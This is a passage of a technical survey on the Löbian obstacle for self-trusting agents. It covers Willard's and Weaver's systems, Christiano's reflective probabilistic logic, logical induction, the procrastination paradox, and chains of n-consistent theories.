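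Willard's systems calculate with subtraction and division, whose results never exceed the numbers they start from. They can still be strong in other respects. For any consistent theory of arithmetic, Willard constructs a system that proves all of that theory's never-statements, rewritten in terms of subtraction and division.

Willard's theories vouch for themselves through an extra axiom, which in its simplest form is "no proof of 0 = 1 exists from these axioms, including this one". This axiom can be added to any theory. Adding it to PA produces an inconsistent theory, by Gödel's second theorem, but Willard proved that his theories stay consistent. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) attributes the difference to how fast numbers can grow. Doubling the number 2 ten times gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while squaring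 it ten times gives a number with 1,025. With multiplication, a short proof can therefore define a number long enough to code a statement about that same proof, and arguments like Gödel's depend on this. With addition alone, each step adds at most one binary digit, so the number is too short and the argument fails.

Two of the conditions behind Löb's theorem, the one that combines proofs and the one that turns a proof of X into a proof that X is provable, require that longer proofs exist. The usual derivations of both need growth that Willard's theories cannot establish. These theories must fail at least one of the theorem's conditions, because a theory that met them all could not consistently prove its own consistency.

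These theories can recover little of what they lose. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák, showed that no consistent theory of this kind can verify its own consistency for ordinary proofs if it proves that every number has a next one. A theory can still prove that any two numbers have a sum if its self-consistency axiom covers only restricted kinds of proof, such as semantic tableaux, which do not infer Y from X and "if X then Y". Willard showed that nearly all theories that prove any two numbers have a product cannot verify their consistency even for these restricted proofs. He also concedes that the axiom proves consistency in one line, so it expresses an "instinctive faith" without justifying it.

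### Trust up to a bound

Some of the theories in Willard's 2001 paper prove both their own consistency and his "Tangibility Reflection Principle", which states that if the theory proves a statement, the statement holds up to x for every "tangible" number x. "Up to x" means that each "for every number" covers only numbers up to x, while each "there is a number" is unchanged. In the version for theories that cannot prove that every number has a next one, x is tangible if some number v exists with x < v–1. Every ordinary number meets this condition, but the theory cannot prove that all numbers do.

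An eventual statement, such as "the letter arrives at some time", contains no "for every number" of the kind the principle restricts, so the restriction leaves it unchanged. The theory therefore proves that if it has a proof of the statement, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory that contains PA can prove this for every eventual statement.

For a never-statement such as "the dam never bursts", the theory can infer only that the dam holds up to each tangible step. This is the reverse of Christiano and Fallenstein's true chain, where each theory trusts the next about never-statements but not about eventual ones. The argument from consistency used there requires that if the dam bursts, there is a proof that it does. Willard's theories cannot show that such a proof always exists, because the proof's code may be larger than any number they can prove to exist. Willard proves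 that no consistent theory of this kind can trust itself about all never-statements.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff feared that under Willard's approach, trust would again shrink with each generation of agents. Suppose that agent A considers building agent B, that both use the same theory, and that B has proved the dam safe at every step. The principle lets A conclude only that the dam is safe at the tangible steps, so A has to accept a weaker goal than B's, and an agent that builds A has to accept one weaker still. If there were a largest number N, each generation would lose the top two numbers in its range. Under another version of the principle, in which x is tangible only if it is less than half of some number, ten generations would leave less than a thousandth of the range. In Tκ, B's later start made up for the step lost with each use of trust, but a later start cannot make up for losing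 half the range.

Willard later found a substitute for the missing trust. Some of his theories can infer "the basic axioms do not prove that the dam bursts" from "this theory proves that the dam never bursts". Over the ordinary numbers, this conclusion is equivalent to "the dam never bursts". The theories cannot in general prove the equivalence, so the substitute does not generally let an agent prove that the dam is safe.

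### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, weakened the conclusion that an agent draws from a proof. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver 2013) begins with a machine that may perform some act once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same system and reports when it has proved A. The machine knows exactly how the assistant reasons, yet the report shows only that A is provable. To act, the machine has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. Weaver calls this the problem of naturalistic trust. In the MIRI interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014), he describes such paradoxes as highly counterintuitive.

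A designer could let the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A, but this does not help in some cases. The machine might prove only "A is true or A is provable", which implies neither half. Or its sentence might have the form "A(n) holds for every n", and the machine might prove that each A(n) is provable without being able to prove the general sentence.

Weaver's solution is a new predicate, "is assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. A justification in this sense is a convincing argument, which need not be a formal proof in any fixed system. His axioms include these:

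- If A, then A is assertible.
- If "if A then B" is assertible and A is assertible, then B is assertible.
- If A(n) is assertible for every n, then "A(n) for every n" is assertible, and the other way round.

Weaver leaves out the step from "A is assertible" to A, which he calls release. The assertibility predicate also applies to sentences about assertibility, so a sentence L can be equivalent to "L is not assertible". The system refutes L, because if L held, it would be assertible by the first axiom and not assertible by its own definition. With release, the system could then infer that L is not assertible, since L is false. That is L itself, so the system would contradict itself. For a similar reason, Weaver does not assume that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

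He adds this predicate to a theory that contains PA, together with an axiom stating that all the main axioms are assertible. The system then proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The argument goes through any proof line by line from the axioms, using the rule that what follows from assertible sentences is assertible. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible, though not that it is consistent.

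The conditions for Löb's theorem all hold here, so the system still cannot prove "if A is provable, then A" unless it proves A. It does prove the weaker "if A is provable, then A is assertible". Weaver adds a rule of action that whenever A permits an act, "A is assertible" permits it too. This lets the machine act on its assistant's report. The rule also covers "A is true or A is provable", because A is assertible in either case.

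The rule is safe if the original theory's axioms are true. Weaver proves that the new system then never proves a false arithmetical sentence, nor that such a sentence is assertible. It would not be enough for the original theory to be consistent. If that theory is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the new system is consistent but proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

### A successor that acts

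Weaver argues that a successor that acts is harder to trust than an assistant that only proves theorems. The assistant's report concerns one sentence and one act, and the machine using it decides whether to act. A machine that builds an acting successor has to approve in advance every judgement the successor might make.

In his system, A can prove that whenever B takes an action c, the sentence "if c, then G", where G is the goal, is provable and therefore assertible. "c happens" is then assertible too, and so is G. A has proved "if I build B, then G is assertible", but to be allowed to build B it needs "if I build B, then G". The rule of action does not help, because it applies when a whole sentence is assertible, and here only the last part, G, is.

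Weaver therefore weakens the rule for acting, so that A needs to prove only that G is assertible. If B follows the same rule, A can conclude only that "G is assertible" is assertible. Each generation adds a layer of assertibility, so a parent must accept one more layer than its successor. A designer who allows the first agent a thousand layers gets about a thousand generations, as with the line that starts from PA+1000.

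To make the line of agents endless, Weaver adds an infinite list of unknown numbers κ1, κ2, κ3, …, with axioms stating that each is one greater than the next. The first agent may accept κ1 layers, the second κ2, and so on. The enlarged theory is consistent because ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite selection of these axioms, though satisfying all of them would require ordinary numbers to decrease forever, which is impossible. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and suggests thinking of κ1 as some unspecified, very large number.

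He assumes that his earlier theorems carry over to the enlarged system. The safety theorem requires true axioms, however, and without them the new licence becomes worthless:

1. For each n, the system proves κ1 ≥ n, using n of the new axioms. It can also prove that it does this for every n.
2. Since its theorems are assertible, "κ1 ≥ n" is assertible for every n.
3. By the axiom about "for every n", the sentence "κ1 is at least as large as every number" is assertible.
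4. The system refutes that sentence, because κ1+1 is larger than κ1. So 0 = 1 is assertible.
5. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so every goal is assertible, with any number of layers.

The system remains consistent, but under this rule every agent may take any action. Weaver's scheme therefore supports assistants and finite, but not endless, chains of acting successors. Weaver instead proposes forbidding the second agent to act or, for a machine that rewrites itself, restricting which parts of its program it may change.

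Weaver suspected that any endless line of acting agents must be nonstandard in some way unless the problem itself changed. Christiano and Fallenstein's chain, from the same month, shows that it need not be nonstandard when the goal is that something never happens.

### Knowledge without introspection

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists describe rational agents with logics in which "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ" replaces "the theory proves φ". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that Löb's theorem can arise in these logics too. The provability conditions become rules about knowledge: the agent knows every theorem of the logic, it knows what follows from what it knows, and if it knows something, it knows that it knows it (positive introspection). The language must also contain self-referring sentences, such as "if I know this sentence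 is true, then 1 + 1 = 2".

The most common logic of knowledge, S5, has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. Its negative introspection axiom says that if the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not. Positive introspection follows from these two axioms. If the language has self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem then holds for knowledge. The agent also knows "if I know φ, then φ" for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it knows every φ, including false ones. Jaakko Hintikka's logic S4, which assumes positive introspection directly, fails in the same way.

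The standard logic of belief, KD45, allows false beliefs but has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes every theorem, including this axiom, so Löb's theorem implies that it does believe a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows the same pattern.

Defenders could ban self-referring sentences, but Ahrenbach replies that people use them. Game theory also depends on common knowledge, whose definition refers to itself: everybody knows φ, and everybody knows that this is common knowledge. He therefore drops positive introspection for both knowledge and belief, and with it negative introspection. In the first of his two logics, an agent may believe φ only if it does not also believe that it doesn't know φ. The second requires only that the agent does not *know* that it doesn't know φ. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in either logic.

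But both logics keep the axiom that known things are true and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, which together give a contradiction. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know λ". If the agent knew λ, then λ would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know λ, so λ is true. This proves λ, so by the rule the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. This is the paradox of the knower. The argument does not use introspection, so dropping introspection does not prevent it, and Ahrenbach's logics are consistent only if the language excludes such sentences.

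The logics would be hard to apply to an agent that acts on proofs, even without this problem. If "knows" means "the theory proves", the axiom that known things are true is full trust, and positive introspection holds for every theory that contains PA. A designer therefore cannot simply drop positive introspection. Ahrenbach considers giving up the truth axiom instead, but leaves that to later work because it would conflict with the whole tradition of Western philosophy.

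### The same goal in the three systems

| Proposal | What it gives up | What the system proves about itself | Licence for a successor that acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willard | Proof that products always exist, and in some theories sums and next numbers too | It is consistent, and any eventual statement it proves is true | For eventual goals; for never-goals, over a shrinking range |
| Weaver | The step from "assertible" to "true" | All its theorems are assertible | For finitely many generations |
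| Ahrenbach | Introspection | Nothing about proofs | None |

Ahrenbach's logics cannot express times or acts, so they cannot state a goal such as a letter arriving at some time. In Weaver's system, the machine can post the letter itself as soon as its assistant reports a proof that posting it leads to its arrival, and the letter does arrive if the original theory's axioms are true. Weaver's system also helps agents that work side by side, since an agent using Tκ cannot fully use a theorem that its contemporary has proved.

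Willard's theories come closest to what a builder needs. He wanted to know how people find the energy to think when Gödel's theorem seems to deny them confidence in their own consistency, but his principle applies directly to machines that build machines. Suppose that A and B both use his 2001 theory for ordinary proofs, and that B takes an act c only if the theory proves "if c, then the letter arrives at some time". If c is a single event that a finite calculation can check, this is an eventual statement, so A can conclude that it is true. B also needs a fallback that A can prove will work, such as the ordinary post, because "nothing of importance happens" is a never-statement and the principle covers it only up to a bound. With that fallback, A may build B, and B may build a successor with the same theory.

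This arrangement does not refute the general claim, which requires every theory to contain PA. Consistency also does not guarantee that the letter arrives. Willard proved a stronger result for a class of related theories, including one that keeps addition. If such a theory has only true axioms and proves that something happens at some time, then it happens at a step number less than half the square root of the proof's code.

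Any goal that one of these theories can prove will eventually be met therefore has a deadline, even if none is stated. The deadline hardly matters for a letter, since even a short proof has a code with hundreds of digits, but it does matter when the wait is extremely long. Suppose a plan succeeds only once a certain hydra is dead, and the hydra survives N cuts, one at each step. The proof's code must then be larger than 4N², so it needs about twice as many digits as N. For hydras of even modest height, N has more digits than anyone could write down, although PA can prove that the hydra dies.

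## Trusting a successor's probabilities (2013–2016)

An agent that accepts a 90% chance of success does not need a proof that its successor will succeed, so a designer might hope to avoid Löb's theorem by giving agents probabilities instead of proofs. Paul Christiano brought such an idea to a week-long MIRI workshop. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the forum post that announced the result, he, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent the week proving that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that might work. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. The new language still cannot define its own truth, but it has a symbol for the system's own probabilities, and the system's beliefs about them are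 right to within any margin, however small.

### Probabilities of statements about probabilities

The system starts from a base theory such as PA and gives every statement a probability. The assignment is coherent, which means that theorems of the base theory have probability 1, the probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 1, and no statement is more probable than one that follows from it. Because the language has a symbol for the assignment, some statements are about the system's own probabilities. The reflection principle governs those. For every statement φ and all fractions a and b:

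If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, then the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b.

"Certain" means that the system gives the statement probability 1.

The post tests the principle on W, a probabilistic relative of Gödel's sentence: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The test covers each probability the system could give W.

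| Probability of W | What the system believes about that probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | It is certainly below 30%, which is what W asserts | W gets probability 1, a contradiction |
| Above 30% | It is certainly above 30%, so W is false | W gets probability 0, a contradiction |
| Exactly 30% | It certainly lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, and within any narrower margin | No contradiction |

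So W has a probability of exactly 30%, but the system can't be sure of that figure. It gives a 30% chance that the figure is slightly below 30%, because that is the statement W, and a 70% chance that it isn't. An outside observer who knows the exact figure can see that W is false.

The proof that such an assignment exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. For any assignment, there is a list of all the true statements about it of the form "the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b". Some coherent assignment gives probability 1 to every statement on this list, because the base theory has no axioms about the new symbol and so cannot contradict the list. The theorem then shows that some assignment gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list, and so describes itself correctly.

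Kakutani's theorem works only if small changes in an assignment do not suddenly remove entries from its list, which is why the principle uses strict inequalities. A probability strictly between 29% and 31% stays in that range after a small enough change, but a probability of exactly 30% is no longer exactly 30% after any change. In the discussion under the post, one of the paper's authors reports that they also tried intervals that include their endpoints, without success.

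### What a builder could do with this

PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. The probabilistic system does better because, for every φ, including statements about its own probabilities, it gives at most a 10% chance to the combination "φ has a probability above 90%, and φ is false". If φ has a probability of 90% or more, "φ is false" has at most 10%, and so does the combination. If φ has less than 90%, the system is certain of that, so the combination has probability 0. The same argument with 100% in place of 90% shows that the system is certain of "if φ has probability 1, then φ", which is full trust for each single statement.

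Löb's theorem does not apply, because the first of its three conditions fails. A theory that proves X also proves that it proves X, but a system that is certain of X is certain only that the probability of X exceeds 0.9, 0.99 and every other fraction below 1. One example is the sentence G, "this sentence has a probability below 1". If G did have a probability below 1, the system would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G. So G has probability 1, and the system is certain that G's probability is below 1.

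Suppose now that agents A and B both use this system, and that B takes an act only if it gives the act more than a 90% chance of achieving their goal. For each act on B's list, A can put at most a 10% chance on "B's estimate is above 90%, and the act fails". If B has fifty acts to choose from, these bounds add up to 500%, so they don't limit the chance that B's act will fail unless A also knows which act B will take. Without that knowledge, A needs a general principle that covers all of B's estimates at once.

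The system cannot accept such a principle. The forum post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that if the reflection principle holds of a coherent system, the system gives probability 0 to the statement that it is coherent and that the principle holds for every φ. The proof needs only the sentence G. Suppose the statement is true. If G were also true, its probability would be below 1, the system would be certain of that, and G would then have probability 1, which is a contradiction. So the statement implies that G is false. Since the system gives "G is false" probability 0, it must also give the statement probability 0.

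The post grew out of an attempt to get around the difficulty gradually. A system that assigned even a tiny probability to its own reliability could condition on it, then repeat this to trust itself more and more. A probability of 0 rules this out. Some coherent assignments give the general principle probability 1 but violate it.

The result came without a working scheme for successors, and the post announcing it did not claim one. The post names two gaps. Nobody had worked through the case of an agent that modifies itself, and the proof shows that a probability assignment exists without showing how to compute it. As one reply in the discussion points out, the second gap cannot be closed for this kind of system, because no program can give more than 50% to every theorem of PA and less than 50% to every statement that PA refutes. Having such an assignment would also undermine the purpose of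 the exercise, because the agent would already be certain of everything its base theory could prove, and a cleverer successor using the same theory could tell it nothing new about arithmetic.

A commenter raised a further difficulty, about choosing between acts. Let H be the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 10%", which has a probability of exactly 10% for the same reason that W has 30%. An agent may take either $5 or a gamble that pays $10 if H is false and nothing if H is true, which is worth $9. Yet the agent's probabilities can be coherent and obey the reflection principle while it is certain that it will take the $5 and believes it would probably lose if it gambled. The agent gives gambling probability 0, and the reflection principle does not constrain beliefs about what would follow from an act with probability 0. An agent that is certain it will never build B could be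 just as wrong about what B would do.

### The button goes unpressed again

Fallenstein and others found that the procrastination paradox returns in this system. Agent n again acts at step n and can press the button or leave it to the next agent. All the agents use the same assignment. Each presses the button unless it gives at least a 99% chance that a later agent will press. Let E(n) be the statement "some agent after agent n presses". A short proof needs only coherence and the reflection principle:

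1. Suppose that, for some n, E(n) has a probability below 99%.
2. E(n+1) implies E(n), so E(n+1) also has a probability below 99%.
3. By reflection, the system is certain that E(n+1) has a probability below 99%. Under the agents' rule, it is therefore certain that agent n+1 presses.
4. If agent n+1 presses, E(n) is true. So E(n) has probability 1, which contradicts the first line.

Every agent therefore believes there is at least a 99% chance that a later agent will press the button, but no agent ever does. The proof also works with 100% in place of 99%, in which case each agent is certain that the button will be pressed.

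The third line reintroduces the paradox. If an agent doubts E(n+1), it is certain that the next agent has the same doubt and will press. Trust in the next theory about φ(i+1) played the same role in the procrastination theorem. The argument doesn't depend on how sure the agents have to be, so lowering the required confidence does not help.

Suppose E(0) and all the later statements have probabilities above 99%. By reflection, the system then assigns probability 1 to agent 1 not pressing, to agent 2 not pressing, and so on for each agent by number. Yet it still assigns more than 99% to *somebody* pressing. This can't happen in ordinary probability theory, where the chance that somebody ever presses is the limit of the chances that somebody presses by step 10, by step 100, by step 1,000 and so on, which here are all 0.

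A designer cannot simply add that rule about limits, because it is incompatible with the reflection principle, as the sentence G shows. The system is certain that the probability of G is below 1, so it is certain that the gap between that probability and 1 is larger than 1/N for some whole number N. But by reflection, for each ordinary N, it is also certain that the gap is smaller than 1/N. The rule about limits does not allow the system to be certain that such a number exists while ruling out each ordinary number with certainty.

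*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a post that credits the result to Fallenstein, proves that every coherent assignment that obeys the reflection principle and contains PA gives probability 0 to any set of standard theories. A standard theory here is a complete description of a world in which the numbers are the ordinary ones and the symbol for probability denotes ordinary probabilities. Like the fully trusting chains in Yudkowsky's note, whose theories have only nonstandard models, the system gives up soundness and can therefore fail to complete eventual goals.

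The same post shows that the loss can be described differently. Probability theorists usually require additivity over infinite lists, so that the chance that at least one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their chances. If a designer requires this only for finite lists, the same probabilities can be spread over standard theories alone. They then behave like a random whole number that is equally likely to be any number, where each number has probability 0 but the chance of getting some number is 100%. In each of these theories the button is still pressed at some ordinary step, but the chance that it has been pressed by any given step is 0.

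### Agents that consult an oracle about one another

Researchers found a similar failure with reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's system. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "is the probability that this program outputs 1 above 40%?", even when the program consults the same oracle. It avoids paradox because it can answer at random when the probability is exactly the one in the question.

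In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent asks an oracle whether a later agent is certain to press the button. The agent must press if the chance is below 100%, and may do anything otherwise. A program computes whether agent i or a later agent presses by querying the oracle about agent i+1 and those after it. Suppose that for some agent i, this program has less than a 100% chance of outputting "yes". Then the chance that a later agent presses is also below 100%, so agent i must press and the program is certain to output "yes", which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore tell every agent that a later press is certain. This leaves every agent free not to press, so the oracle can consistently give that answer even if no agent ever presses.

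One commenter blamed the missing base case, which the last agent supplied in the finite line of button agents. The button gets pressed if the agents are ordered so that the line must end, either because the world is finite or because the first agent built in such an ordering. Another commenter asked why the paradox needed solving. The answer was that an endless line of agents that each trust the next would be desirable, since it would let agents build successors without limit, but that such a line is unsound. The commenter accepted this but still found the paradox hard to take seriously, because so many methods of reasoning fail in infinite situations and such situations seem so unlikely.

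Fallenstein suggested changing the agents' values so that sufficiently late acts can make only a small difference to the total value. The agents could then see that passing the task on for ever loses value, and Fallenstein expected that one could prove that they act optimally. This restricts the agents' goals, and the restriction is not always small. A commenter asked whether there is any length of time such that a wonderful civilisation that lasts that long and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts for ever. The remedy excludes the values of anyone who answers no.

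The oracle scheme keeps trust but gives up completing eventual goals, unless the designer excludes goals for which a very late success is worth as much as an early one. If nobody ever presses the button, the agent's certainty that someone will is also false. No computer can implement the oracle, so the scheme does not solve the problem of a successor that thinks for longer than its builder.

### A market in mathematical statements

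*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm that a computer can run. It assigns a probability to every statement of a formal language and revises the probabilities day by day as it gets more time to compute. Like real reasoners, it may on any given day not yet have worked out simple consequences of the facts it has.

"Logical Induction" (2016) describes an algorithm's probabilities as prices on a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 40% on day n means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 40 cents that day. A separate program publishes theorems one by one. A trader is a program that reads the prices and quickly decides what to buy and sell. The algorithm that sets the prices is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited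 amount.

From this single requirement Garrabrant and colleagues derive a theorem about self-trust. It compares the price on day n with the price on a later day, f(n), which may be as far off as day 2ⁿ. It covers any sequence of statements φ(1), φ(2), φ(3), …, one for each day, that a program can write out quickly. The statements may take any logical form and may be about the algorithm's own prices. Roughly, the theorem is this:

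On day n, the algorithm gives φ(n) a probability of at least p, conditional on the price of φ(n) being above p on day f(n), up to an error that goes to zero as n grows.

For example, φ(n) might be the statement "the digit of π at position 10ⁿ is a 7". On day n the algorithm cannot work out the digit, and it learns to give such statements a probability of about 10%. By the later day it may have had time to find the answer. On day n the algorithm does not know what the later price will be, but it accepts that if that price is above 90%, the digit is a 7 with a probability of at least 90%. A builder needs this kind of trust to rely on a cleverer successor without having to predict the successor's conclusion.

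The proof idea is a trade that exploits repeated mispricing. Suppose that, day after day, the algorithm prices the combination "φ(n), and the later price is above 90%" a cent below 90% of its price for "the later price is above 90%". A trader buys one share in the first and sells nine tenths of a share in the second, which leaves a cent over. If the later price is not above 90%, both are worthless and the trader keeps the cent. If it is above 90%, the first share is now equivalent to a share in φ(n), which the trader can sell for more than the 90 cents owed on the second. The trader makes at least a cent each time, and an algorithm that allowed this forever would not be a logical inductor.

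The condition "above p" in the exact theorem is gradual. It has no weight when the later price is p, full weight once the price exceeds p by a chosen small amount, and a weight that rises evenly in between. A sharp cut-off would make the theorem false. Let φ(n) be "the price of this statement on day f(n) is not above 30%". If the later price is above 30%, φ(n) is certainly false, however large n is. With the gradual condition, the later price settles so close to 30% that the condition has almost no weight. As in Christiano's system, self-reference makes a small imprecision unavoidable, and here the designer can choose how small.

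### One decision on one day

This theorem gives no guarantee to a builder that must decide on day 1,000 whether to hand a job to its successor. For any margin, the algorithm's trust falls short by more than that margin on only finitely many days, but the theorem doesn't bound how many such days there are or when the last one occurs. A designer could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days.

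The guarantee is also weak for unlikely conditions. The error applies to the combination of φ(n) and the later price, so if a builder gives only a 1% chance that its successor will become confident of φ(n), an error of half a percentage point in the combination can halve the probability the builder gives φ(n) in that case. In an endless line of successors, each one relies on the next, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the errors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. This brings back the worry that small risks add up, which was Yudkowsky's reason for wanting proofs.

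Replacing proofs with probabilities weakens the guarantee even for goals that something never happens. If a dam will burst, a consistent theory that contains PA never proves "the dam never bursts", but a logical inductor can give that statement a high probability on day 1,000 and correct it only after the burst.

The market does better on soundness than Christiano's system. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of a single statement tends to 100% only if the base theory proves that statement. If the base theory is sound, the price of a false statement therefore never tends to 100%. But the market gives up the guarantee of trust at any given time.

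### A press that the market expects for ever

The trading argument shows how the button causes trouble here too. Suppose agent n acts on day n and presses if the price of E(n), "some agent after agent n presses", is below 99 cents. The prices are computable, so a finite calculation settles whether agent n presses, which makes E(n) an eventual statement.

Suppose that infinitely many agents press. A trader can wait for a press, buy one share in E(n) that day for less than 99 cents, and hold it until the next press proves E(n) and makes the share worth $1. The trader then starts again. It never has more than a dollar at risk, and it gains more than a cent each time, without end. A logical inductor doesn't allow that, so only finitely many agents press. (Traders have to vary the amounts they buy smoothly with the price, but buying smaller and smaller amounts as the price rises just past 99 cents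 meets this condition.)

After the last press, the price of "some later agent presses" therefore stays at 99 cents or more forever, although the statement is false. Self-trust does not correct the price, because the later price on which the algorithm relies is just as high. A trader who bets against the press can never collect a profit, because a share in E(n) becomes worthless only when the base theory refutes E(n). The theory never refutes any of these statements. If it did, the price of that statement and the prices of the later ones would sink towards 0 until an agent pressed, but the last press has already happened. If someone bets that an event will eventually happen, the market can settle the bet when the event happens, but if it never does, there may be no day on which the market can settle the bet.

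If a button needs only one press, an agent might press it early on, when prices can be almost anything, though the theorem does not guarantee this. The outcome is worse for a task that must be done repeatedly. If agents must replace a filter whenever it clogs, and each leaves the work to later agents whenever the price of "a later agent replaces it" is at least 99 cents, then at some point the filter is replaced for the last time, and every agent after that is at least 99% confident that a later agent will replace it.

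## Which goals a true chain can cover (to December 2025)

Replacing proofs with probabilities did not solve the problem for eventual goals. Agents that act on proofs have two endless chains available so far. Herreshoff's is unsound, and Christiano and Fallenstein's is true but covers only never-goals. The procrastination theorem shows that trust about Σ2 statements must fail at some link of any true chain that a program can list. It leaves open eventual goals, such as a letter arriving, and Π2 goals, such as every request being answered. Logicians have settled both cases in work on the strength of theories that does not mention agents.

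Their starting point was Gödel's second theorem, which also rules out a circle of theories that each prove the next consistent, because the first could combine the proofs to prove its own consistency. Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could instead list an infinite sequence of such theories. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay proved that it can, but only if PA does not prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next consistent. Łełyk and Walsh cite a 1985 textbook for the result, so it is much older than the chain from the 2013 workshop.

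Visser's chain, whose theories have full trust but are unsound, also predates the workshop. In *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, Visser (1988) contrasted descending chains like this one with ascending chains, in which each theory proves the soundness of the one before, and warned that descending chains "rest on presumption".

### Levels of soundness

Łełyk and Walsh measure how sound a theory is by which true statements can be added to it as axioms without contradiction. A theory is *n-consistent* if every true Πn statement can be added this way. For n = 0 this is ordinary consistency, because a theory that contains PA already proves every true statement that a finite calculation can settle.

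For theories like these, n-consistency is equivalent to soundness for Σn statements. If a theory proves a false Σn statement, the negation of that statement is a true Πn statement, and adding it to the theory produces a contradiction. Conversely, if adding a true Πn statement produces a contradiction, the theory already proves the negation of that statement, which is a false Σn statement. Soundness for Σn also implies soundness for Π(n+1), for the same reason as with the fires.

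| Level | Sound for | Goals at this level | Can a program list an endless chain whose theories have this soundness and prove it of the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-consistent | Π1 | The dam never bursts | Yes |
| 1-consistent | Σ1 and Π2 | The letter arrives at some time; every request gets an answer | Yes |
| 2-consistent | Σ2 and Π3 | From some day on, nobody catches smallpox; every machine has a last breakdown | No |

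A goal like "every request gets an answer" is no harder to pass on than one like "the letter arrives". A true chain cannot cover goals of the form "from some time on it stays so". These include some that a designer of learning systems might want, such as that a program eventually stops making mistakes.

Trust at level 1 also covers the whole rule of action, because combining the null outcome (a never-statement) with an eventual goal gives a statement no more complex than Π2.

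### A chain that is right about eventual statements

Pakhomov and Walsh built the first chain listed here for the middle level. They start from elementary arithmetic (EA), a weak part of PA that has addition, multiplication and powers of 2, and allows induction only for statements a finite calculation can check. Let EA(0) be EA, and let EA(k+1) be EA with the axiom that EA(k) is 1-consistent. This chain follows the same pattern as the finite line PA, PA+1, PA+2, but with a weaker base and trust limited to level 1.

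To make such a line endless, one can start it at a number that the theories take to be finite but that exceeds every ordinary number. Herreshoff's guard has this effect, because his theories prove that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. But that theorem is a false eventual statement, which a 1-consistent theory may not prove. Pakhomov and Walsh therefore needed a false statement from one level higher. Their theory T_n is EA with one extra axiom, φ_n:

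> Some number p encodes a proof in IΣ2 of an eventual statement that is false, and EA(p–n) is 1-consistent.

IΣ2 is PA with induction restricted to Σ2 statements, and p–n counts as 0 if n is larger than p. T_n can prove that T_{n+1} is 1-consistent.

1. T_n checks the ordinary numbers up to n. If one of them encodes an IΣ2 proof of an eventual statement, that statement is true, and a finite calculation confirms it. So p must be larger than n.
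2. EA(p–n) therefore has at least one layer of trust, and its axiom is that EA(p–(n+1)) is 1-consistent.
3. By φ_n, EA(p–n) is itself 1-consistent. It remains so with two more axioms, that p encodes the proof in question and that the statement it proves is false. The first is a finite check and the second a never-statement, and both are true if φ_n is.
4. The enlarged theory proves φ_{n+1}, so T_{n+1} proves nothing that the enlarged theory does not. T_{n+1} is therefore 1-consistent.

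All the theories are 1-consistent. Every φ_n follows from IΣ2 together with the claim that IΣ2 is not 1-consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory stays consistent when one adds the claim that it is inconsistent. Similarly, a 1-consistent theory stays 1-consistent when one adds the claim that it is not 1-consistent.

But the theories are not fully sound. IΣ2 is part of PA, so it proves only truths, and the number p does not exist. Every φ_n is false, and each theory proves the false Σ2 statement that some event never happens even though IΣ2 proves it does.

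An agent with a Σ2 goal could fail because of this. Suppose its goal is for a lamp to stay lit from some time on. A machine goes through IΣ2's proofs of eventual statements one by one. It keeps the lamp lit until the current statement comes true, then switches the lamp off for a moment and moves on. T_n proves that the machine will get stuck at a statement that never comes true, leaving the lamp lit forever. In fact every statement comes true, so the lamp flickers forever.

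### Making the chain true

Łełyk and Walsh have a more general construction, which gives a chain at the middle level over PA itself. It uses an auxiliary theory U, which states that one can add any finite number of layers of level-1 trust to PA and the result will be 1-consistent. T_n consists of PA and possibly one more axiom:

> T_{n+1} is 1-consistent.

T_n has this axiom if and only if a guard condition holds: every eventual statement that U proves, by a proof numbered up to n, is true. A program can list the axioms of T_n by printing those of PA while it searches for the event that each of these statements promises. Once it has found them all, it prints the extra axiom. Since U is true, the search always succeeds.

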